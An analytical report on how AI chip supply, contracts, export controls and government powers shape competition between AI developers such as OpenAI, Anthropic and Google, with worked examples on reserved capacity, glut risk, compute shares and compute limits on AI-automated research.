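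OpenAI is also adding suppliers but remains much more dependent on Nvidia. Parekh cited Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that OpenAI had committed to spending about $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030.

Flexible software is of little use if nobody has spare chips. A developer that gets 25 units of compute from each of four suppliers will lose a quarter of its compute if one withdraws and the other three are full. That is better than losing everything, and Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who thought Anthropic had more room for error than smaller developers for this reason. But the analyst also distinguished contracted capacity from capacity that is actually running.

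Anthropic can also send a customer's question to whichever chips are free, but a large training run is harder to move because it needs thousands of similar, connected accelerators for weeks. Anthropic said in May that Amazon remained its main cloud provider and training partner, so losing Amazon's compute would probably hurt Anthropic more than losing the same amount from a smaller supplier.

The different chips also share many suppliers, especially TSMC and the three memory makers. An earthquake that stopped TSMC's factories would disrupt production of all these chips. Broadcom works on chips for Google and OpenAI and has a partnership with Meta that runs through 2029, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

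TSMC would struggle to hold back one developer on purpose, because it sells to chip designers. To stop Anthropic, TSMC would have to restrict every kind of chip that Anthropic can use, which would also hurt Anthropic's competitors and TSMC itself. OpenAI's own accelerator is more exposed, because TSMC could refuse to make it without affecting anyone else's chips.

### When governments decide who gets chips

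Governments can override the choices of every company in the supply chain. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced accelerators to China. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba therefore can't freely buy the chips their American competitors use, however much they offer. The controls can widen an American lead over China, but they have little effect on which of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google leads, because all three operate under the same rules.

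Some American lawmakers have wanted to put domestic buyers first. In October 2025, the Senate passed a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made sellers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. Amazon and Microsoft supported the proposal, while Nvidia opposed it. Congress left the measure out of the final law.

The Commerce Department adopted a similar idea in January 2026, when it set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200, an older accelerator, to China. Exporters had to certify that these sales would not delay American orders, and they could send China at most half as much H200 computing power as they sold in the United States. Rules like these give American buyers as a group higher priority, but Nvidia still decides which of them get the chips.

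The US government could use the Defense Production Act to choose between American buyers. This 1950 law, whose main powers Congress has to renew every few years, lets the government prioritise orders it considers necessary for national defence. The supplier must normally accept such an order and fill it before any ordinary orders that conflict with it.

Suppose Nvidia has promised to deliver 100 accelerators to OpenAI in March, and the Pentagon then places a priority order for 40 of them. OpenAI would get 60 on time and have to wait for the rest. Even if its contract set a delivery deadline, OpenAI could not collect damages for the delay, because the law protects companies that break a contract to comply with such an order.

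The law's reach is limited, because an American order to Nvidia does not bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The government is not known to have used the law to move accelerators from one AI developer to another. Pentagon officials threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, but they wanted access to the company's models on the military's terms and were not seeking its chips.

The same dispute led to a more serious threat to Anthropic's compute. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor or supplier could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all do business with the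 military, to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

The formal designation in March was much narrower. It restricted the use of Claude in Pentagon work but did not stop contractors from selling compute to Anthropic. The laws behind it cover what the government and its contractors buy for government work, so they affect Anthropic mainly as a seller.

Courts have disagreed about whether the designation was legal. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled that it was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). A month later, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

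Anthropic's suppliers kept doing business with it while these decisions were pending. By the end of May, it had signed large new agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom and had begun renting compute from SpaceX, a major military contractor. There is no sign that Anthropic lost any compute because of the designation, though some suppliers or lenders may have become more cautious. A ban as broad as the one in Hegseth's first statement would have been far more dangerous for Anthropic, because it would have applied to its main suppliers of Trainium chips, TPUs and GPUs at the same time.

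## What happens to reserved capacity when the shortage eases?

A long contract fixes what a developer pays for compute, but the market price can change a lot before the contract ends. If the market price falls below the contract price, a developer that reserved early pays more than rivals that waited. It may also have to pay for compute it can't use.

### The odds that justify reserving

Suppose a developer can reserve accelerators for next year at $3 per chip-hour. If the shortage continues, the same chips will rent for $5 an hour, and in a glut they will rent for $2. Reserving saves the developer $2 an hour in a shortage and costs it $1 an hour in a glut, so reserving saves money on average only if the chance of a shortage is more than one in three. With 100,000 chips running all year, the developer would save about $1.75 billion in a shortage or overpay by about $0.88 billion in a glut.

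A leader with fast-growing revenue can justify reserving chips even when a shortage is less likely. During a shortage, it may be unable to rent more chips at any price and have to turn customers away. If each chip-hour would have earned it $9, a reserved hour is worth $9 to the leader rather than $5. It then gains $6 in a shortage and still loses only $1 in a glut, so reserving pays if the chance of a shortage is above one in seven.

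Growth also makes mistakes cheaper. A company that reserves 100 units and needs only 80 may grow into the other 20 within months.

But a glut might arrive because customers have lost interest in AI. The leader would then have idle chips, and if its contract barred it from renting them out, it would lose the full $3 an hour.

| Buyer | Value of a reserved hour in a shortage | Value in a glut | Reserving pays if the chance of a shortage is above |
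|---|---|---|---|
| Can always rent more at the market price | $5 | $2 | 1 in 3 |
| Fast-growing leader that would have to turn customers away | $9 | $2 | 1 in 7 |
| The same leader, if it can't use or resell the chips in a glut | $9 | $0 | 1 in 3 |

Buyers have been able to get large discounts by signing long contracts. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, put the July rent for Nvidia's GB300 at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a six-year contract. One-year rents would have to fall by 41% before a six-year customer paid more than one renewing every year. Cape Fear Advisors found a bigger gap in October. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million a year per megawatt, while five-year contracts at several companies brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million.

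Suppliers accept a lower price on long contracts because their lenders want a long commitment, usually five years, backed by a hyperscaler. Smaller buyers can rarely offer that. According to Nishball and colleagues, companies that run existing models for customers refused to sign for more than a year, and the few neoclouds still offering one-year rentals sometimes wanted full payment in advance. During a shortage, long contracts therefore give large developers more compute at a lower price.

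The discount gives less protection against a rival that waits and then signs a long contract. If the six-year price fell by 35%, from $4.00 to $2.60, the earlier buyer would pay $1.40 an hour more per chip than the rival until the earlier contract ended, or about $1.2 billion a year on 100,000 chips.

### Why a glut weakens a lock-up

A developer with an expensive contract can still match a newcomer's prices. It owes the contracted $3 per chip-hour whether or not it uses the chip, so using it costs only the $2 it could get by renting it out. But the developer has $1 less per chip-hour than the newcomer to spend on its next model.

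During a glut, the leader also has little reason to keep spare chips from its rivals. If it refuses to rent them to a rival, it loses $2 an hour and the rival finds the same kind of chips elsewhere. In a shortage, refusing might hold the rival back.

Some developers have already begun to resell capacity. Brokers told The Information that AI startups were quietly trying to get rid of rented capacity (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). One seller makes tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business, according to Faisal's *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (2026), so a failed business isn't its reason for selling. One broker expected developers to rent out more chips between training runs, when the chips would otherwise sit idle.

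Larger blocks of capacity are returning to the market too. Parekh reported in late November that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's older H200 chips. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 per chip per hour, 23% below the market rate. Renting them all for a year would cost about $2.2 billion, which few startups could afford, but SpaceX could divide them among many tenants.

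A leader with money and growing demand can use a glut to add to its compute, so returned capacity doesn't always go to a weaker rival. Faisal wrote that Anthropic took over, presumably at a steep discount, excess capacity that SpaceX's AI unit had bought.

### Was there a glut in late 2026?

In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. Rents on some multi-year contracts for Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks. Server makers were cutting prices and offering faster delivery to clear their stock.

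Nvidia, however, had just reported record quarterly revenue, was planning to raise prices and still had more demand than it could supply. The table shows how much the rental market varied.

| What was for rent | Change in price | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Some multi-year contracts for advanced Nvidia chips | Down 30% to 40% | A few weeks to late November |
| SpaceX's smaller Blackwell clusters | Down 20% to 35% | Late November |
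| B300, on the rental platform Ornn's index | Down 24% | Since mid-October |
| H200, on the same index | Down 16% | Since early November |
| B200, on the same index | Down 9% | Since early November |
| Large clusters for training, according to Elon Musk | Still rising | Late November |

Even after these falls, B200 rents were 48% higher than in late August, by Parekh's figures. A developer that signed a long contract in the spring probably doesn't regret it, though one that signed at the October peak may already. Another measure put the B300's fall over a month at only about 7%. Eugene Cheah, chief executive of the startup Featherless AI, rented B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20% below October's average rent, a smaller drop than The Information reported.

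Much of the surplus comes from SpaceX and from neoclouds that lost Chinese customers when the United States tightened its export rules. SpaceX rents out most of its chips on short terms and expects many newer ones to reach the market in 2027, so it has reason to fill idle machines quickly. Its new price of $10 to $12 an hour for small Blackwell clusters is about what Anthropic and Google already paid, which means that small tenants had stopped paying extra for scarcity.

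Those rules left Chinese developers short of both chips they could legally buy and chips they could rent abroad, while some of the capacity meant for them became available to Americans. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had surged to $2.8 million.

Rents also depend on the type of cluster. Musk said they were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that didn't need fast connections between chips, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise*. Gavin Baker, an early investor in Nvidia, said that companies looking for at least 1,024 GPUs couldn't find enough even if they paid more than November's prices. Both men gain from high prices, and Musk's company rents out large clusters. But their account fits the needs of large training runs, which require many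 chips with fast connections. A small cluster can help a startup serve its customers without enabling it to train a model that competes with the best.

Servers can also go unsold while working compute is still scarce. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese news report, listed expensive financing and slow data-centre construction among the causes of weaker demand. A company that has lost its loan or is waiting for its building can't use the servers it planned to buy, so chips pile up even though developers would rent them once they were running.

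So the surplus looked limited at the start of December and was concentrated in small clusters, older chips and capacity that Chinese firms had to give up. The fall in multi-year rents is harder to explain this way, because it affected new chips. It may mean buyers expect supply to catch up. In June, JPMorgan forecast that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

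AI chip rents fell after an earlier shortage, then recovered. During that shortage, startups signed "crazy three- and four-year deals" without knowing whether they would survive that long, Roman Chernin of the neocloud Nebius told The Information. Supply then caught up, and *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, by the data-centre equipment installer Introl, put the fall in H100 rents at 64%. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that demand for H100s held firm or grew in late 2025, though most observers had expected rents to keep falling as the newer Blackwell chips arrived. A startup with a three-year contract from 2023 could therefore have overpaid for most of its term and then lost its chips just as they became scarce again.

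### Orders that vanish

Nvidia's waiting list may shrink faster than its customers' real needs, because buyers that expect rationing inflate their orders. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang showed in their 1997 paper *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* that inflating orders makes sense for each buyer if the supplier fills the same fraction of every order.

The same three researchers described what happened when Hewlett-Packard had to ration its LaserJet III printer. Orders surged, and managers couldn't tell which were real. Once the company could make enough printers, many resellers cancelled their orders, and Hewlett-Packard had spent millions of dollars on unneeded stock and capacity.

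Dividing the supply differently can remove the reason to exaggerate orders. Say a chip company has 100 accelerators, and one customer needs 80 while another needs 40. If the company divides them in proportion to orders, honest customers get about 67 and 33. The larger customer can get its full 80 by ordering 160, which leaves the other with 20. The company could instead promise each customer up to half and give any chips one doesn't order to the other. The smaller customer would then get 40 and the larger 60, and neither could get more of what it needs by inflating its order.

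In *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999), Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere found that a rule that invites exaggerated orders may lead the supplier to build more capacity, and that switching to a rule that encourages honest orders can lower profits for the supplier and even its customers. In the example, the honest rule also favours the smaller customer, so a supplier might adopt it to get better forecasts and end up narrowing a leader's advantage.

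In another paper the same year, Cachon and Lariviere studied suppliers that allocate by past sales. This rule stops customers from inventing orders, but it encourages them to buy more than they need now to get a larger share later. For AI chips, it would favour whoever was already the biggest buyer.

Even mild exaggeration by customers could account for the whole shortage that Nvidia has described. Their forecasts implied that its sales would double in fiscal 2028, while its supply would allow growth of 75%. If customers had overstated their needs by one seventh, real demand would also grow by 75%, and supply would meet it. High rents in October suggest that much of the demand was real at the time, but they are weak evidence about orders for 2027. Nvidia takes advance payments and checks buyers' data centres, which makes exaggeration harder.

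### Apple's memory and Cisco's parts

In November 2005, Apple made agreements with five companies to secure flash memory until 2010 and said it would pay them $1.25 billion in advance. Flash was scarce, and Apple needed large amounts for its new iPod nano music player. Prices fell sharply in 2006, but Apple still needed the memory, as it sold 39 million iPods in its 2006 fiscal year, up from 22 million the year before. It applied the advance payments to its purchases over the following years.

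Apple could also afford the loss if the agreements proved a mistake, since the payment equalled about 9% of its previous year's revenue. The agreements helped Apple stay far ahead in music players, but they did not shut out every competitor. SanDisk, which made its own flash memory, became the second-largest seller of music players in the United States in 2006.

Cisco, the leading maker of computer networking equipment, fared much worse. Parts were scarce in 2000 and customers faced long waits, so Cisco ordered heavily and lent money to its suppliers. Some customers had placed the same order with several sellers and planned to cancel the extras. When spending on networks collapsed, Cisco's revenue fell 30% from the previous quarter, to $4.7 billion in the three months to April 2001. It wrote off about $2.25 billion of inventory it no longer expected to sell.

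Cisco's experience resembles the risk Nvidia takes with its $390 billion of supply commitments more than the risk a developer takes by reserving compute. Many of Cisco's parts were made specially for its products, so it couldn't easily sell them to anyone else. A developer with too many accelerators can usually find another tenant, though perhaps at a steep discount. Cisco still remained the leader in its industry, partly because it had plenty of cash. OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments are far larger relative to their revenue than Cisco's were.

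### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic must pay for much of its compute regardless of demand, but most of its customers are free to leave. In the first half of 2026, about 80% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to Kahn. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Even if they made all of those purchases in the 12 months after September, the revenue would cover about 15% of the compute bill Anthropic expects for that period.

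A fixed compute bill makes a modest fall in revenue much more damaging. A developer with revenue of $100 billion and a compute bill of $70 billion has $30 billion left for everything else. If revenue falls by 20% and the bill stays the same, only $10 billion is left.

Lower prices can reduce revenue even if customers stay. By Parekh's figures, the price of Anthropic's tokens, the small pieces of text it charges for, fell by 49% between late August and late November. Anthropic would have to sell almost twice as many tokens to earn the same amount. More efficient models can make up for this by producing more tokens on the same chips, but competitors with efficient models would also need fewer chips, which could contribute to a glut.

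Anthropic could reduce some of its spending on computing capacity if demand fell. It can end its SpaceX contracts by giving notice before it has to break any long commitments. It made a small adjustment of this kind when it decided not to renew the H200 lease. Its minimum payments to Amazon and Google are set over the full term of each contract, so it may also be able to spend less in a weak year and catch up later. These options would help in a short slump but not in several years of low demand, because the minimum payments and chip leases would still fall due.

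Anthropic is also trying to make its revenue more predictable. Kahn reported that it offers businesses cheaper tokens if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts pass some of Anthropic's risk to customers and, like take-or-pay contracts for chips, discourage them from switching, in this case to OpenAI or Google. Buying compute years in advance may therefore limit rivals' access to customers more than their access to chips.

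## How much can allocation change the size of a lead?

A developer can lead its rivals in compute while owning hardly any chips. OpenAI rents almost all of its compute from cloud companies. Google owns more AI chips than anyone else, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably uses less than half of the chips Google has running.

### Who owns AI chips and who uses them

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts other chips to H100 equivalents by comparing their capacity for 8-bit operations, a basic kind of AI arithmetic. Google's seventh-generation TPU, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

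Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of this compute, up from 63% in early 2024. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Chips owned, in H100s | Share of the total | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5.0 million | 25% | Google DeepMind, search and advertising, cloud customers such as Anthropic |
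| Microsoft | About 3.5 million | 17% | Cloud customers such as OpenAI, its own AI products |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 12% | Cloud customers such as Anthropic |
| Meta | About 2.3 million | 11% | Its AI lab, choosing posts and advertisements |
| Oracle | About 1 million | 5% | Cloud customers such as OpenAI |

Ownership and use can differ widely, as in Google's case. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts with Google's 5.0 million and assumes that about 69% were running, because new chips take time to install. That leaves 3.4 million. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which includes companies paying to use Gemini. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. That gives DeepMind about 1.6 million, though Epoch AI says these percentages involve a lot of guesswork.

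Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives similar estimates for four other developers. The last column assumes that 16 million H100s' worth of chips were running worldwide.

| Developer, end of 2025 | Compute it could use, in H100s | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
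| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The world total of 16 million comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which assumes chips take about three months to install. If they take six months, the total falls to 12 million and OpenAI's share rises to about 15%. Either way, no developer was close to controlling the world's compute, and OpenAI may not have had more than DeepMind.

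These figures are now almost a year old. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI in compute. An OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and OpenAI's at 1.9. Parekh reported that Anthropic was heading for 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending was growing more slowly, tripling each year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

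If the world's running compute tripled in 2026 and OpenAI's quadrupled, as Epoch AI thought likely in May, OpenAI's share would have grown from 11% to about 15%.

### What a bigger budget buys

Suppose there are 100 units of compute for rent. A leader spends 20 and its rivals spend 80 between them, so each unit costs 1 and the leader gets 20 units. If the leader doubles its budget to 40, buyers spend 120 on the same 100 units and the price rises by 20%. The leader now gets about 33 units, a third of the supply, which is 67% more compute for twice the money.

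The leader's rivals still spend 80, but that now buys only 67 units. If there are four equal rivals, each drops from 20 units to about 17. The leader used to be level with them and now has twice as many units as each, partly because it has forced them to pay a higher price.

The larger the leader is, the less extra compute it gets by doubling its budget, because its extra spending raises the price of everything it buys.

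| Leader's share before | Share after doubling its budget | Increase in its compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |

To go from 20% to half of the supply, the leader would have to spend 80, four times its original budget.

This assumes that rivals don't respond. If they double their budgets too, the price doubles, every share stays the same and only the suppliers gain. The result also depends on supply. If suppliers can provide 110 units instead of 100, the leader gets 83% more compute rather than 67%. If suppliers keep the price at 1 and run a waiting list, as Nvidia appears to do, the leader's extra money buys no additional compute unless they agree to sell it more.

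Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens the world could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold.

Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, used Anthropic's example to argue that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop leading developers from adding compute. If that is right, their budgets can keep growing faster than supply, but more of each increase will go toward higher prices.

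### Three years of new chips

A leader can gain a large share without taking any existing chips from its rivals, because factories add so many new ones. Suppose the world's stock doubles every year, no chips retire and the leader starts with 20% of the stock. The table compares a leader that wins half of all new chips with one that suppliers limit to a quarter.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
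|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's compute | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Leader that wins half of new chips | 20 | 70 | 170 | 370 |
| Its share | 20% | 35% | 43% | 46% |
| Leader held to a quarter of new chips | 20 | 45 | 95 | 195 |
| Its share | 20% | 23% | 24% | 24% |

After three years, the first leader has 1.9 times as much compute as the second. With supply doubling every year, the leader held to a quarter would reach 370 units about eleven months later.

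More generally, suppose the leader starts with a share s of the world's chips and gets a share q of each year's new chips. If the world's stock is multiplied by g each year, the leader's share after t years is q + (s − q)/gᵗ. The second term shrinks quickly, so after a few years the leader's share depends far more on q than on s.

Supply has recently grown faster than this example assumes. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that total compute had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, report that the compute of chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total compute will slow towards it. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

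| Change to the example | Share if favoured | Share if held to a quarter | Ratio | Months of supply growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 24% | 1.9 | 11 |
| Supply grows 3.3 times a year | 49% | 25% | 2.0 | 7 |
| Supply grows 2.5 times a year | 48% | 25% | 1.9 | 9 |
| Supply grows 1.5 times a year | 41% | 24% | 1.7 | 17 |
| A fifth of old chips retire each year | 48% | 25% | 1.9 | 12 |
| The favoured leader wins 30% of new chips, not half | 29% | 24% | 1.2 | 3 |
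| The policy lasts only one year | 35% | 23% | 1.6 | 8 |

Allocation delays a leader most when supply grows slowly. The ratio is a little smaller in that case, but making up the difference takes much longer. A shortage that held growth to 1.5 times a year would therefore give suppliers more influence over the length of a lead than they have had during the fast growth of recent years.

Half of all new chips is also a large share for one developer. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic together would be taking half of new compute by the end of 2027 and would control most of the world's usable compute by 2028, according to the Chinese news item *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* from 华尔街见闻. By the formula above, a buyer that takes half of new chips can approach but never exceed half of the total, so the two companies would need more than half of the new chips in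 2028 for his forecast to come true.

If the leader and one other developer split half of the new chips evenly, each would get a quarter. So to hold the leader to that share, a supplier might only have to keep selling to both.

In Epoch AI's own illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute between them. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the chip industry. The leader in the example slows down in the same way, with its compute growing 3.5 times in the first year, when it wins half of new chips, but only 2.2 times in the third.

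Measuring compute in H100-equivalents may understate the advantage of getting new chips first. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have improved more at running agents than at 8-bit arithmetic, so two developers with the same number of H100-equivalents may be able to serve very different numbers of customers.

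### How many months ahead?

A developer with twice the compute isn't necessarily a year ahead in its models, because much of its compute goes to serving customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and about half for research and development. If a leader has 100 units and uses 50 to serve customers, while a rival has 60 and uses 20, the leader has 67% more compute overall but only 25% more for research (50 units compared with 40).

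Even if all the extra compute goes into training, the lead may be shorter than the growth of supply suggests. The compute used to train the largest models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a developer limited to 1.9 times less compute could train the same model about five months later, less than half of the eleven months in the example.

Better algorithms shorten the delay further. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If this trend and the growth in training compute both continue, the same 1.9-fold difference in compute corresponds to only about three months of progress.

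This would be a small gain from getting half of the world's new chips. But the calculation assumes that both developers' algorithms improve at the same speed. The developer with more compute can run more experiments, and if that makes its research faster, its lead will keep growing.

### Does compute limit AI-run research?

Developers already use AI for much of their research, and some researchers expect it to take over most of the rest. If AI can then improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips, the result would be a software-driven intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes several ways a shortage of compute might prevent this. A developer may lack chips to run its AI researchers, to test their ideas, or to train a new model using the ideas that worked.

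Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and a standard formula from economics. A simple version is:

R = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

R is research output, K is compute and L is labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute limits research however much labour there is.

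The table applies this to a developer whose research labour suddenly grows a hundredfold because AI can do the work. The values of σ are illustrative.

| | Research output if σ = 2 (substitutes) | Research output if σ = 0.5 (complements) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 1, labour 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compute 1, labour 100 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Compute 2, labour 100 | 33 | 3.9 |

With plentiful AI labour, doubling compute raises research output by about 8% in the first case and nearly doubles it in the second. A leader with twice its rival's compute for a year gains about one extra month of research in the first case and almost twelve in the second, so suppliers' choices could matter very little or a great deal, depending on σ.

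Whitfill and Wu found that compute and labour are substitutes in their basic model, but complements in a second model that takes into account how large the best AI models have become. The second result makes sense if researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones. A developer whose compute grows fourfold can't run any more of these tests if each one also needs four times as much compute.

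The second model seems closer to how developers work, since some ideas that improve a small AI model don't work in a large one. But many useful experiments can be run on AI models much smaller than full size. The data also end before AI agents did much research, so the answer could be different now.

Even if labour can replace compute, chips still matter, because AI researchers run on them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this. In the model, better technology lets each chip do more research work and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. Getting more work from each chip helps whoever has the most chips, but as long as some essential tasks still need humans, those tasks limit how much a developer gains from more chips. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it probably understates how much compute matters.

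*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds the wider evidence mixed on whether limits on compute would prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion. It also cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill of whether growth in research labour can more than offset diminishing returns. A value above 1 means that progress accelerates, and their central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The data are limited, according to the paper.

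If such an explosion happened, the compute a developer already had running would matter much more than its contracts for later years. By value, about half of Anthropic's commitments fall after 2030, which could be too late to affect the outcome. A short head start would also matter more. If AI made research three times faster, a three-month lead would equal nine months of progress at the old speed.

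### What forecasts assume about compute shares

Some well-known models of AI progress are of little use for studying competition between developers. GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, calculates how investment increases the world's effective compute, the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do more of the economy's tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. GATE treats AI development as a single industry, so it can't predict how far one company will get ahead. It does treat chips and algorithms as interchangeable in one respect, since doubling either the number of chips or the efficiency of the algorithms doubles effective compute.

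*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In its compute forecast, Romeo Dean predicted that the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year and that a leading developer would have 15% to 20% of it by the end of 2027. The predicted share looks reasonable so far, since OpenAI may have had about 15% at the end of 2026.

In one of the scenario's two endings, the US government uses the Defense Production Act to make the leader's American rivals sell it most of their compute. The leader's share jumps from 20% to 50%. In the three-year example, a leader that won half of all new chips still had only 46% at the end. Forced sales could therefore increase a lead much faster than ordinary purchases can, and they would also leave the rivals with far less compute.

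In *AI 2027*, the leader begins to pull away before this happens, with only about a fifth of the world's compute, because it uses AI to speed up its own research. If the scenario is right about that, a supplier that limited the leader to 20% of the world's compute would not prevent a large lead. The same limit could slow the leader considerably if experiments need much more compute than the scenario assumes.

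### Compute or better algorithms?

Anthropic's recent success is evidence that compute alone doesn't decide who leads. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI and probably less than DeepMind. Yet by May 2026, Epoch AI thought DeepMind was behind both Anthropic and OpenAI at using AI agents to write software. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to its *Our latest work*. Better algorithms and training data, or a better choice of what to work on, seem to have made up for Anthropic's smaller supply.

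But the gap in research compute may have been smaller than the gap in total compute. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, while OpenAI spent about half. If Anthropic's share was 60%, for example, it had roughly 0.7 million H100s for research and OpenAI had 0.9 million. Anthropic also got much more compute during 2026, so it built its newest models with a larger supply than it had a year earlier.

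Chinese developers are another reason to think algorithms matter. Epoch AI described open models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind the best in quality, although all Chinese companies together owned only about 5% of the world's AI compute. They can also rent chips abroad, and the 5% excludes smuggled chips. But even if the true figure were twice as high, they would together have had about 2 million H100s, not much more than OpenAI alone. This shows that a developer can follow closely with little compute. It is weaker evidence that one could take the lead, because followers can learn from what the leaders publish and from how their models behave.

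The best argument for the importance of compute is that algorithms spread more easily than chips. An engineer who changes jobs can take an idea to a competitor, while a data centre stays with whoever has leased it. If two developers know the same methods, the one with more compute will usually train the better model. Another argument is that a new method may be worth most to the developer that already has the most chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the biggest improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones.

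Developers believe that compute matters. In its prospectus, Anthropic said that building its models depended on access to "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini reported. But Anthropic needs much of that compute to serve customers, so its spending doesn't prove that more chips would make its research much faster.

The evidence best fits the view that algorithms can decide who gets ahead and compute affects how long the lead lasts. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year at the start of 2026 and about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company used revenue from its popular models to pay for far more compute, which it can now use to train better ones. Suppliers can't stop a developer from having a good idea, but they can limit how much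 of its success it turns into a lasting compute advantage, for example by selling it a quarter of new chips instead of half.
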